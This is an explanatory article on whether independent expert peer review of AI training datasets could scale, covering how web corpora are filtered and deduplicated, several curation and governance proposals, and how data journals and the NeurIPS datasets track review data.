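# Peer review of AI training datasets: whether expert curation can scale, and what it would cost

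## What is in a training dataset, and what does peer review do?

A training dataset is the material an AI model learns from. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most of that material is text, including web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. In peer review, scholarly journals ask independent specialists to judge a manuscript before publishing it. Most training data reaches a model without comparable review, and whether that could change depends a good deal on what the data looks like and what reviewers do.

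### Tokens, and two kinds of data

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The usual method for building the list of possible tokens, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters, joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and repeats this until the list reaches a chosen length. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual length at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word such as "the" gets its own token, while the name of an uncommon drug may be split into several.

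Developers report the size of their training data in tokens, which can be converted approximately to words. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) counts 4.19 million tokens as 3.23 million words, or about 0.77 words per token. That rate applies to ordinary English. It differs for computer code and for other languages, many of which need more tokens to express the same thing, so any word count for a whole corpus (a large collection of training text) is rough.

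Models are trained in stages that use very different data. In pretraining, which comes first, the model processes an enormous corpus, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Nearly all of its information about the world comes from this stage. Post-training then uses a much smaller set of examples, ratings and tasks to shape how the model behaves. For instance, the model learns to answer a question instead of continuing it, or to decline to help with a crime.

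DeepSeek-V4, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, shows the current scale of pretraining. DeepSeek (2026) trained the smaller version of the model on 32 trillion tokens and the larger one on 33 trillion, or about 25 trillion words at the rate above. The corpus contains web pages, code, mathematics, text in many languages, and long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. *LongCat-2.0*, on another Chinese model, reports more than 35 trillion tokens. The electronics company Xiaomi gives 48 trillion for its MiMo-V2.5, which seems to be the largest total disclosed by any developer by late 2026, but not all of it is text because MiMo also learns from images, video and sound. Some developers give no total. NVIDIA, which hosts the leading Chinese model Kimi K3, lists the size of the model's text training data as "undisclosed".

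Totals like these, which count training tokens, can be larger than the amount of distinct text a reviewer would face, because a developer may train a model on the same text more than once. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, describes weighing how often a small, good source can be repeated before the gains shrink.

Hardly anyone wrote this material for AI. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies billions of public web pages into an archive. Common Crawl supplied 85.3 percent of Dolma, an openly published corpus of three trillion tokens, according to Barolo. Developers add books, papers and code from public repositories, some of it under licence, and several run their own crawlers. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* lists licensing, crawling, human writing and annotation, and machine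 generation among Amazon's ways of getting data. Arcee AI trained *Trinity Large* on 17 trillion tokens curated by an outside firm, and more than 8 trillion of them were machine-generated. By contrast, Microsoft AI kept text from language models out of pretraining and tried to remove any that was already in its web data.

Post-training data is far smaller than pretraining data, and people are much more involved in producing it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned to follow instructions from about 13,000 prompts with example answers, and OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers and rank the model's outputs. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek was using 1.5 million examples at the equivalent stage for its V3 model. If each example averaged a thousand tokens, which is only a guess, the set would be about one ten-thousandth the size of V3's pretraining corpus of 14.8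 trillion tokens.

The form of post-training data has changed too. For DeepSeek-V4, the company first trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good attempts. A single model then learned from all the specialists. Much of post-training data now consists of tasks paired with a scoring method, and reviewers would have to check the scoring as well as the question, because a badly built scorer can reward wrong answers to a good question.

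### One web page on its way into a corpus

Suppose a parents' website has a 300-word page on giving paracetamol to small children, copied from a clinic's leaflet, and whoever copied it typed 1,500 milligrams instead of 150. Microsoft AI has described in unusual detail how it processes web pages, so we can follow this page through that process.

First, a program called a crawler visits web addresses and saves each page it finds, unless the site's owner has posted a notice asking crawlers to keep out. Another program, Trafilatura, strips out the menus and layout code, keeps the running text and records its likely language. Filters then check for adult content, breaches of company policy and addresses on a blocklist. The paracetamol page passes all of these filters.

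Deduplication comes next. The web is full of copies, and a model that sees the same passage many times tends to memorise it at the expense of learning anything more general. Exact copies are easy to find: a program reduces each page to a short code, and identical pages give identical codes. For near-copies Microsoft AI uses a technique by the name of MinHash, which breaks each page into short overlapping runs and estimates a similarity:

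similarity = runs that appear in both pages ÷ runs that appear in either page

Pages that score above 0.8 count as duplicates. If the runs are five words long, a 300-word page contains 296 of them, and changing one number changes five. The parents' page and the clinic's original therefore share 291 of their 301 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.97. The program will drop one of the two pages, regardless of which has the correct dose.

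Suppose the page with the misplaced zero survives. A small language model turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly captures what a text is about and how it reads. Other programs score the embedding for educational value, writing quality, density of information, and "factual accuracy and reliability". A quality classifier, a program trained on example judgements, uses these scores to rank the page against all the others, and the bottom 70 percent of English pages are removed. The misplaced zero probably has little effect on the score of a page that is otherwise clear, sober and well spelled. Rules about punctuation, word counts and repeated phrases then remove many of the remaining pages. The rest are sorted by quality into bins, which help determine how much weight each kind of page gets in training.

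The counts below are Microsoft AI's own, for the pages from its own crawler.

| After this step | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Crawling and text extraction | 1.2 trillion |
| Policy, adult-content and blocklist filters | 794 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 423 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 190 billion, of which 73.4 billion in English |
| Quality classifier and text rules (general English pages only) | 4.6 billion |

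About one crawled page in 260 ends up among the general English pages. The overall share kept is higher because pages in other languages and pages about science or programming go through separate but similar pipelines. For science pages, a language model marks each section of the text "keep" or "remove".

Microsoft AI's staff inspected websites by hand to find those full of machine-written text, and they explored and labelled samples to see where filters were going wrong. For web pages about programming, the company used about 2,000 human labels to tune an automatic judge, which then helped to select a dataset of 233 billion tokens. All of this work is aimed at the filters, and no step requires anyone to read a given page before it enters the dataset. Somebody might come across the paracetamol page in a spot check, but even if the staff had looked at a million of the 4.6 billion surviving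 pages, which would be a very large effort, the odds of seeing it would be about one in 4,600.

Microsoft AI tests its data one source at a time. It trains a new model on a mixture in which that source makes up half, then measures how well the model predicts a range of texts it has not seen. This is a good test of whether a source is useful, but it will not detect one wrong dose on one page.

### What a journal does with a manuscript

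Peer review follows much the same procedure across the sciences, though journals differ in the details. Authors submit a manuscript, and an editor screens it for scope, completeness and obvious faults, rejecting many without consulting anyone. For the rest, the editor looks for two or three researchers who know the subject and had no part in the work. These referees, who are usually unpaid and often anonymous to the authors, report on what is wrong with the manuscript and whether the journal should publish it. The authors revise it and answer each criticism, the referees may look again, and the editor decides. A round takes weeks at best and often months.

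In peer review, referees mostly judge the authors' account of their work. They rarely repeat an experiment, and many never open the underlying data, so honest mistakes and some fraud get through. Peer review shows only that a few competent outsiders went through the argument and that an editor thought the authors had met their objections.

Four features of peer review look worth copying for data. The first is independence. A referee has no stake in the paper's success, and journals ask referees to declare conflicts of interest. In the pipeline described above, the developer chose the sources, built the filters and judged the results by how well its own models performed. This is a reasonable way for a company to work, but it includes no independent reviewer.

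Expertise matters just as much. A pharmacist or a children's doctor would catch 1,500 milligrams at a glance, but a software engineer might well miss it. Journals manage this by specialising, so an editor in paediatrics needs only paediatricians as reviewers. A web corpus covers every subject people write about, so a panel able to judge all of it would need people from every profession.

Journals also give referees a written standard, which tells them to assess, for example, whether the methods are sound and whether the conclusions follow from the results. Without one, two referees can disagree simply because they are judging different things. A standard for training data is much harder to write, because a false statement is not always a defect. Novels are full of false statements, and a model trained on no conspiracy theories would have trouble recognising one. Somebody would have to decide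 whether "good" means true, well written, lawful to use, safe, or useful to the finished model, because a page can easily meet one of these criteria and fail another.

The last part of peer review is the power to reject, without which a referee's report is only advice. Corpus builders reject far more material than any journal does, but they are also the people who want the data. The effect of a rejection also depends on whether it applies to a page, a source or an entire corpus. A developer can lose one page without harm, but rejecting a corpus could delay a model, and an outside reviewer would probably need the backing of a publisher, a customer or a law to enforce that decision.

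Peer reviewers usually read a short manuscript, but DeepSeek-V4's corpus would fill about three billion manuscripts of 8,000 words each, far more than experts could read in full at any plausible cost. Anyone who proposes peer review for training data therefore has to say whether reviewers would see every item, a sample, or a description of the whole.

Writers often conflate data peer review with curation, documentation and auditing. Curation is deciding what to include in a dataset, what to correct and what to leave out. Documentation is a written account of where a dataset came from, what it contains and how its makers assembled it. An audit is an examination of a finished dataset, usually by people who did not build it. Data peer review is an assessment by independent experts before a dataset is accepted for publication or use. A curator who spotted the paracetamol page could delete it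 or remove the extra zero. Thorough documentation might record which website the page came from without correcting the dose. An auditor might find the error, quite possibly after several models had been trained on it. A peer reviewer would have to find it before the dataset was accepted and have the power to keep the page out.

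## Who has proposed expert review of training data, and what would be reviewed?

Under the proposals described here, reviewers would examine a dataset's sources, its written description, or the way a team builds it. No expert would read every document in the corpus. The proposals differ on what should happen when a dataset falls short, and several leave that open.

### Archivists as a model

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, come closest to proposing item-by-item review. They compared how AI researchers gather text and images with how archives acquire documents. Archivists begin by deciding what they want, while developers who scrape the web take what is easy to get and ask few questions about it, an approach Jo and Gebru described as "laissez-faire".

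Staff at Stanford's Hoover archives explained their procedure to Jo and Gebru in an interview. Committees write a mission statement, which names the subjects the archive exists to document, and a more detailed policy on what to collect, what to refuse and where to look. When a collection becomes available, a professional curator appraises it for fit with the mission, rarity, authenticity and likely value to later generations. A processor then goes through the accepted material by folder or document, indexing it and throwing out anything irrelevant or too private to keep. Staff record their decisions throughout.

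An archive can therefore reject a whole collection before anyone reads every item in it. The nearest equivalent for a web corpus would be accepting or refusing whole websites. A curator with medical training might refuse a parents' website as a source on drug doses and accept the clinic's. This would keep out the paracetamol page with the misplaced zero even though no one had read it, but it would also exclude any good pages on the same site.

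Many archivists belong to professional bodies with codes of ethics, whose panels judge alleged violations case by case and can withdraw membership. Jo and Gebru want data collection to become a similar full-time profession, so that curators have a reason to resist employers who want data quickly. Curators would still be employed by the developer, so they would be less independent than journal referees.

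Jo and Gebru's worked example is WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. OpenAI collected about 8 million documents linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had at least three net upvotes. American Reddit users were disproportionately young, male and urban, and their votes decided what the model would learn from. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement that states this limit clearly. They also proposed a companion collection of English from people who write little online, such as residents of rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods. Staff would gather it through interviews, oral histories and community archives. A committee with outside experts would rule on sensitive material such as extremist writing.

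Even here, the experts would decide about doubtful categories rather than read all 8 million documents. Microsoft AI has about 575 times as many general English pages, even after all its filtering. Jo and Gebru acknowledged that full-time staff and careful records would be expensive for large datasets, and left for further study how far their methods would scale.

### Limiting the data or reviewing the build

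In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) proposed that teams budget for documentation when planning a dataset and collect only as much data as they can document thoroughly within that budget. They warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when a team does not document a dataset as it grows and the dataset becomes too large to document afterwards. Under their proposal, the team would set the limit before collecting data and would not need outside approval.

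How strict this rule is depends on what "thoroughly" means. If one entry per website is enough, software could write most of the record, and a corpus could still contain billions of pages. If the makers have to know what the pages contain, the rule would forbid every large corpus now in use. Bender and colleagues lean towards the stricter reading, since they want makers to choose what goes in instead of scraping everything and filtering out the worst, as developers have done.

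A Google team accepted that datasets would be large and looked for better ways to build them. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, borrowed their method from software engineering, where colleagues review the requirements and the design of a program as well as the finished code. They divided the making of a dataset into five stages, each with its own document and a named owner:

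- In requirements analysis, the team consults the people with a stake in the data and specifies what it needs and for what uses.
- In design, it plans how to meet those requirements, with advice from subject experts, and justifies the trade-offs.
- During implementation, it keeps a diary of what it did and, above all, why.
- In testing, it reports whether the dataset meets the requirements and whether it is safe to use.
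- For maintenance, it plans who will find and fix errors, and with what money.

Hutchinson and colleagues would treat every dataset as "guilty until proven innocent" and have independent peers check it during and after development. Each test should ideally produce a pass or a fail, and if it can't, the requirement it checks is probably too vague. Other testers would act as attackers, looking for harms the requirements don't cover, such as leaked personal details or correlations that amount to stereotypes.

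A requirement that medical pages be "of good quality" is too vague for any dataset to clearly fail. A program could try to test every health page, including the paracetamol page, against a more specific rule, such as that no page may give a child's dose above the limit in a standard drug reference. A pharmacist who spent an afternoon writing that rule would probably catch more errors than one who spent the afternoon reading pages. But the rule catches only overdoses, and somebody has to think of each kind of error in advance.

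The Google team offered less on enforcement. It adopted an account of accountability in which people supply information, a forum discusses it, and the forum then imposes consequences. The team concentrated on the information, so a company could follow the whole procedure, write a damning test report and still train on the dataset.

### DataRubrics: scoring a dataset from its paper

By 2025 many dataset makers were filling in forms to document their datasets. The best known is the datasheet, a questionnaire that Gebru and other researchers proposed in 2018. It covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, distribution and maintenance, as well as the legal and ethical questions it raises. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, argue that such forms describe a dataset without measuring its quality. The questions are open-ended and have no criteria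 for a good answer, so a vague answer counts as much as a careful one and readers cannot compare two datasets. Some conferences use checklists, but the options "yes", "no" and "not applicable" do not fit cases such as a dataset that people labelled with a model's help. Without better guidance, reviewers tend to judge a dataset by its size or its number of languages, because those are easy to see.

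DataRubrics, the scheme that Winata and colleagues propose, has ten dimensions:

1. Sources: whether people or models produced the material.
2. Annotators: who labelled it, and what expertise and background they had.
3. Novelty: whether it is new, translated, derived from other datasets or simply collated.
4. Creation: how fully the makers document the way they built it.
5. Task utility: what part it plays in training or testing a model.
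6. Annotation guidelines: whether the labellers, human or machine, had clear instructions, criteria and examples.
7. Quality assurance: who validated the data, and how.
8. Human languages: which ones it covers.
9. Non-human languages: which formal or symbolic notations it covers, such as those for proteins.
10. Code: whether the makers have published the code that built it.

For each dimension, a scorer picks all the labels that apply from a fixed set, gives a reason, and points to the passage in the paper that supports it. A language model can do this too, because the scheme includes a template that limits the model's output to the permitted fields.

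The researchers scored papers both by hand and automatically. For the hand-scored part, they took 100 papers submitted between 2022 and 2024 to the datasets track of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference with its own review rules for datasets. Not all of them had been accepted. An expert in the relevant field annotated each paper, and a second expert checked and corrected the annotations. For the automated part, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to score samples of up to 100 papers a year from conferences on machine learning, language, vision and speech.

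The team rechecked 100 of the human annotations using the model's output and judged 26 percent of them wrong, even though a second expert had already checked them. In many of these errors, the experts had recorded human labelling as a model's. GPT-4.1-mini made similar mistakes. A simple rate of agreement between people and the model would therefore be hard to interpret, because some disagreements are due to human error and some agreements are shared errors. Winata and colleagues conclude that a model could help human reviewers catch details they miss. That seems right, but a recheck that relies on the model's output is less likely to expose errors the model also made, so the true human error rate could be higher than 26 percent.

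Accepted and rejected NeurIPS papers reported guidelines for their data collection at similar rates. Winata and colleagues take this as a sign that the conference's standards influence even the papers it rejects. It might also mean that reviewers gave guidelines little weight when choosing papers. The share of papers with model-generated data rose steadily across the conferences, which makes the first two dimensions more useful than they would have been a few years earlier.

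But DataRubrics has the same basic limit as the datasheet. The scorer reads the paper and never opens the dataset, and the model is instructed not to infer anything the paper does not state. A careful paper about a dataset full of misplaced zeros would score well. DataRubrics was also designed for datasets published with a research paper, and most commercial training data has no such paper.

### What governments and funders could require

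A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but a government could also regulate companies that never submit one. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, propose that developers of the most capable models disclose their pretraining and post-training datasets to a government auditor. Regulators would specify what the reports must cover, including the datasets' sizes, sources, composition and filtering methods. Developers would also have to run automated filters to remove harmful material before training. Government safety agencies would write the filtering criteria, and auditors would verify that the filters work.

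Under this plan, software would examine every document, while experts would set its criteria and check its results. Hausenloy and colleagues are mainly worried about catastrophic misuse, such as help with designing biological weapons, and a filter designed to prevent that would let the paracetamol page through. They also discuss having volunteers label random pieces of data as safe or unsafe, much as members of the public sorted pictures of galaxies for the Galaxy Zoo project. A classifier trained on the volunteers' labels would then take over. This could work for obvious hazards, but few volunteers would recognise a wrong dose, and some of the material would be unpleasant to read.

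They would first have data producers plant hidden markers in sensitive documents, so that regulators could learn how often such material ends up in training sets. They would then introduce identity checks on data vendors' customers and reporting duties. Finally, they would make filtering compulsory, but only if necessary.

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president, considered a milder measure in February 2024, when it asked four specialists what minimum standards of data transparency model makers should meet. *Towards Standards for Data Transparency for AI Models* (2024), the proceedings of that discussion, contains no plan for expert review. The speakers wanted basic facts about a dataset, so that an organisation choosing a model could judge whether it suited the job. One of them presented eight standards from an industry alliance, covering details such as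 the data's source, legal rights, date and intended use. A health official on the panel responded to worries about trade secrets by saying that regulators were "simply asking where the store is located" and did not want the store itself. Such facts would help an expert reviewer decide where to look.

The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan addressed quality more explicitly, directing a federal subcommittee to recommend minimum quality standards for biological, chemical, materials and other scientific data used to train models. Those fields have established experts and accepted methods of measurement, so a standard is easier to write for them than for the open web.

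Funders also have influence, because researchers need their money and computers. *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, is about a US plan to give academics subsidised computing and data. Its author and two colleagues had examined how almost 1,000 research papers used datasets, and found that researchers often build new datasets out of old ones, sometimes in ways that create new dangers. At least 20 datasets extend Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of face photographs. One adds race and gender labels, which could help someone build a system that tracks ethnic minorities.

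A single review at publication would have missed that, because the labels were added later. The post therefore recommends oversight for as long as a dataset is in use. Applicants would have to pass an ethical review before they received data or computing time. Anyone who wanted to release a derived dataset, or a model trained on the original, would face further scrutiny, and the public would have a way to report violations. Reviewers would mostly judge how people plan to use the data, and only incidentally whether it is correct. This is one of the few proposals with a real sanction, but it would not cover the largest developers because they don't need the subsidy.

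### The argument about gatekeeping

All of these schemes give somebody a say over what models learn. In *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, Rogers (2021) collected objections to data curation and answered each one. The most serious is that there is no single correct answer to which values, groups and ways of speaking a dataset should represent. Even the meaning of a category can vary between countries. For example, people face discrimination by skin tone in both India and the United States, but skin tone is a proxy for race in the US and for ethnicity, caste and class in India. A review panel from one country could easily judge the other's writing by the wrong categories.

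Rogers accepts that imposing one set of values on everyone would be a disaster, but she argues that leaving the data alone doesn't avoid this, because taking whatever is convenient is also a choice, though an unexamined one. Existing filters support her point. The filter for one well-known web corpus removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual. Bender and colleagues point out that this will have removed a good deal of writing by and for gay and transgender people. Rogers proposes that dataset makers document their choices, so that users know whom a dataset represents and communities can favour products that serve them well.

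That answer works as long as developers are free to choose differently. If a government made one standard compulsory, users who disliked it would have no alternative, however well the regulator documented it. Jo and Gebru separately answer the worry about power by arguing that involving several layers of people spreads it more widely than having one engineer compile a dataset. This is convincing within one company. But a common committee for a whole industry could easily concentrate power, because it would replace the choices of rival developers with different tastes.

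Some critics doubt that curation is the right approach. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg argued, in response to Bender and colleagues, that some uses call for a model of language as people actually use it. Rogers agrees, since nobody can study racism with a corpus stripped of all racist comments. Reviewers would therefore need to know a dataset's purpose before judging it, which is also why the Google team put requirements first. Others would let a model learn from offensive text and then train it to recognise and suppress such text in its output. Rogers calls the choice between the two approaches an empirical question, and notes that testing the alternative would take much of the same work on data.

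Delay is a harder objection to answer. Jo and Gebru concede that committees and records add cost and time. They recommend library consortia as a way to share expenses, but report that these drew complaints in the 1990s and 2000s about bureaucracy and needless committees. They reply that sharing lowers the cost for each member and that large institutions have already made room for datasheets and similar paperwork. Hutchinson and colleagues expect good documentation to save time later, especially when staff leave, but they also call for more evidence on this. The length of the delay depends largely on what the reviewers examine. They can approve a list of sources or a set of tests while the crawler is still running. Reviewing the finished corpus would hold up the training run and might leave very expensive computers idle.

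Review could also entrench the largest companies, which can best afford it. Jo and Gebru saw this happen with Europe's data protection law, because big technology firms had far more resources to comply than start-ups did. Hausenloy and colleagues would apply their reporting rules only to developers who spend above a set amount on training. This would spare small firms the expense, but large firms could still shape the rules. Of the six committee members who contributed to the NAIAC proceedings, three worked for Salesforce, Microsoft and IBM. That does not show bias, and a standard written by people who had never handled training data would probably be worse. But many of the people who know this data best work for companies that would have to submit to review, so any panel would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

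| Proposal | What reviewers examine | Who reviews | When | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Gebru | Sources, then folders or single items | Committees and professional curators | Before and during collection | Curators refuse the material; those who break the code can lose professional membership |
| Bender and colleagues | Whether the budget covers full documentation | The makers themselves | Before collection | The makers collect less |
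| Hutchinson and colleagues | Requirements, design, building, tests and upkeep | Independent peers, subject experts and testers | At every stage | Largely left open |
| Winata and colleagues | The paper that describes the dataset | Conference reviewers, with a language model's help | At submission | A weak assessment, which reviewers may weigh |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Dataset reports and automated filters | Government or other outside auditors | Filters run before training | Filters remove harmful documents |
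| NAIAC speakers | Basic facts about origin, rights and use | Organisations choosing a model | Before they deploy it | No sanction; they can choose another model |
| Princeton CITP | Research plans and derived datasets | Ethics reviewers at the research resource | Before access, and again before release | Applicants get no data or computing time |

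## How well does peer review work on the datasets that already go through it?

Independent experts already review some datasets before publication, mostly for data journals and for a dataset track at the AI conference NeurIPS. Authors now describe their data much more fully where they are required to. But reviewers rarely have to look at the data itself, and in at least one case the reviewers of dozens of papers failed to notice that a dataset was worthless.

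### What data journals ask of reviewers

A data journal publishes data papers, which describe a dataset without drawing conclusions from it. The authors usually put the dataset in a public repository first. *Earth System Science Data*, which covers measurements of the planet, gives its reviewers unusually demanding instructions. In its *Review criteria*, the editors ask them to assess "not just the manuscript but, more importantly, the data set itself".

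The reviewer first reads the manuscript to check that the data are new and that the authors explain their methods in enough detail. The reviewer then downloads the dataset, makes sure it is complete, and looks for error estimates and up-to-date calibration. Next, the reviewer compares the article with the data, looks for implausible values and, if possible, runs statistical tests. A file format that hinders such tests may be grounds for suspicion. Last, the reviewer considers whether someone who didn't work on the dataset could use it. Reviewers rate the dataset's significance, quality and presentation from 1 (excellent) to 4 (poor), and the editor normally accepts only work rated 1 or 2 on all three. The journal posts manuscripts online during review so that other scientists can comment.

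This procedure suits tables of measurements. If someone misplaces a zero in a column of sea temperatures, a reviewer can spot the error on a simple graph without checking each of a million readings. The paracetamol page is harder to catch because a web corpus has no column of doses. Somebody would first have to extract each dose, and the age of the child it was meant for, from billions of pages of prose.

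Other journals ask less of reviewers. The journal *Data*, in its *Guidelines for Reviewers*, asks whether the data are original and their source is well defined. *Guidelines for reviewers* (2019), from the French agricultural research institute INRA, includes checks that the files are complete and match their description, but makes authors responsible for the quality of the whole dataset. *Scientific Data* has a "Technical Validation" section where authors present their own evidence that the data are sound, and a reviewer can judge that evidence without opening the data files.

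Workload is one reason for these limits. The Scholarly Kitchen (2017), a blog about academic publishing, noted that reviewing a dataset properly would probably also mean examining the code that processed it, which is a lot to ask of overworked reviewers. Some repositories, including Dryad and NASA's Planetary Data System, check data when researchers deposit it, but many do not.

### How NeurIPS tightened its rules

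Before 2021, NeurIPS accepted fewer than five papers a year that introduced a dataset. Vanschoren and Yeung partly blamed review rules written for papers about algorithms, in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. Their new track accepted 174 of 484 submissions (36 percent) in its first year, according to their *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*. By 2025 the track had 1,995 submissions and 2,680 reviewers.

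At first, NeurIPS (2021) required authors to supply documentation, a licence, a maintenance plan and a link to the data for reviewers, but let them choose the form of the documentation and where to host the dataset. The review form in NeurIPS's *2023 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Reviewer Guidelines* included a question about whether the authors had constructed the dataset "in a sound way". However, reviewers only had to read the nine pages of the paper and could skip the supplement, where authors often put the documentation.

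In 2024 the organisers began encouraging authors to use Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. A year later they made it compulsory and also required authors to host their data somewhere that would keep it available. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explained in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that reviewers had lacked a reliable way to compare datasets with good practice, and conceded that dataset reviews "still have to mature".

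*Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier rules by requiring every Croissant file to cover the dataset's limitations, biases and intended uses, among other things. The NeurIPS hosting guidelines also call for details of any personal information, how people or programs labelled the data, and evidence that the data measures what its makers say it measures. NeurIPS can reject submissions that leave these fields out.

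For a paper that introduces a dataset, NeurIPS gives reviewers five mandatory checks:

- The Croissant file is present and valid.
- The authors have completed the new fields on limits, biases and uses.
- Reviewers can get the data without asking the authors personally.
- The paper is anonymous, or the authors have justified naming themselves.
- The reviewer has checked an automated report on the metadata.

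None of these checks requires a reviewer to examine any items in the dataset. Reviewers should also "scrutinize data collection and curation practices", but reading the supplement is still optional. They are not allowed to use language models at all, which rules out the kind of machine assistance that Winata and colleagues recommend.

The NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a small sample of any dataset over 4 gigabytes so that reviewers can inspect the data's quality. This is the closest the rules come to item-level review. Four gigabytes of plain English text is roughly a billion tokens, so any modern pretraining corpus would be thousands of times over the threshold. The call does not specify how to choose the sample, so a team could submit its cleanest pages.

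Few developers are likely to submit such a corpus anyway. NeurIPS renamed the track "Evaluations and Datasets" in 2026 and now expects authors to explain how a new dataset would help people evaluate AI systems. Training data remains eligible, but a dataset with no role in evaluation will have difficulty being accepted.

### Better documentation

*On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) provides the best evidence that such rules work. The study used a language model to search 4,041 papers for the information that machine-learning researchers want about a dataset. The papers appeared in two data journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, between 2015 and mid-2023. The study also searched 232 dataset papers from the first three years of the NeurIPS track in the same way.

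| Information in the paper | Data journals | NeurIPS track |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how far the data generalises | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns, such as bias or privacy | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Who collected the data | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Who annotated it | 3.6% | 2.2% |

The journals' figure for social concerns covers only datasets about people, and their figure for annotators covers only datasets that somebody annotated.

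The first three differences are too large to dismiss, but they are easy to over-interpret. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues counted a kind of information as present however vaguely a paper described it. They also drew their list of desirable information from datasheets and similar forms, which NeurIPS had encouraged authors to fill in and the journals had not. About 91 percent of the NeurIPS papers came with such a form attached, so the comparison partly measures whether authors filled one in.

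That result is still useful because it suggests a cheap way to improve documentation. Within the data journals, about 97 percent of papers described how the authors collected the data and what it was good for, which the journals explicitly ask them to do. Authors seem to supply what the instructions mention and omit most of the rest. They write the documentation before any reviewer sees it, so the rules probably account for more of its quality than the reviewers do. Winata and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from rejected NeurIPS papers.

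The last two rows of the table matter a good deal for expert review, because readers have more reason to trust medical answers labelled by pharmacists than by anonymous gig workers. Yet hardly any papers in either group profiled the people who did the work. The 2026 NeurIPS fields include a description of the teams that collected and annotated the data, which should improve reporting if reviewers enforce it.

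### What reviewers notice, and how often they agree

Review reports show how reviewers apply these instructions. In *What Are Journals and Reviewers Concerned About in Data Papers?*, Wang and Xu (2025) studied the guidelines of 22 journals and the reports on 131 papers in *Data*. The guidelines cover a dataset from collection to reuse. In the reports, they identified 18 main targets of comment, including data processing and analysis but also the writing, diagrams and references. Some of the reviewers' effort therefore goes into improving the article, which doesn't help people who only download the data.

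*Peer review of data papers* (2025) examined whether reviewers at *Earth System Science Data*, whose reviews are public, can tell which datasets deserve reuse. Reviewers applied various criteria and found it hard to identify the most valuable datasets. Even so, the paper reports a correlation between their evaluations and later reuse. That is encouraging, but the correlation could arise because reviewers recognise good data or because clear presentation appeals to both reviewers and users.

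Reviewers also often disagree with each other. NeurIPS has measured this twice on its research papers by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The 2014 experiment included 170 papers, and the committees disagreed about whether to accept 25.9 percent of them, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). The 2021 experiment included 882 papers by NeurIPS's own count, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) puts the disagreement at 23 percent.

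This may not sound like much, but NeurIPS rejects most papers, and the committees agreed on many of the rejections. For an author whose paper got in, the more relevant figure is the chance that another committee would have turned it down. If both committees accept the same number of papers, the first will have accepted half of the disputed ones, so:

share of accepted papers the other committee would reject = (disagreement rate ÷ 2) ÷ acceptance rate

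Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of papers and the two disagree on 23 percent. Each committee then accepts some papers that the other rejects, amounting to 11.5 percent of all submissions, or 46 percent of its accepted list. This is close to Beygelzimer and colleagues' estimate that about half the accepted list would change if the conference repeated the process. Committees choosing at random would disagree on 37.5 percent of papers, and three quarters of the list would change. So reviewers do better than chance, but a single panel's verdict is an unreliable way to choose between two decent datasets. Results from more recent conferences are similar. According to *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), independent reviewers agree on which of two papers is better 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

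Disagreement between reviewers matters less if the aim is to keep bad work out. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisited the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence had run, and attributed half of the variation in quality scores to reviewers' subjective judgement. Higher scores went with more citations later among rejected papers, but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the process was better at identifying poor papers than good ones. A developer choosing training data mostly needs to keep out poor data, though neither experiment tested whether reviewers can spot it.

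### The autism photographs

A dataset of children's faces shows how badly review can fail to keep bad data out. In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded more than 2,900 photographs of children and labelled half of them autistic. He said he had taken photographs from "websites devoted to the subject of autism". He then uploaded the collection to Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing datasets, and researchers began using it to train programs meant to recognise autism from a child's face.

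Doctors diagnose autism by assessing behaviour, and the dataset does not identify the children, so nobody can confirm which of them have the condition. It is also doubtful that their families agreed to the use of the pictures in research. *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, a December 2025 news report in The Transmitter, counted at least 90 publications that cited some version of the dataset. If each had only two reviewers, there were at least 180 chances to ask where the labels came from. Some of those publications may only have mentioned the dataset, but Springer Nature alone planned to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters that had used it.

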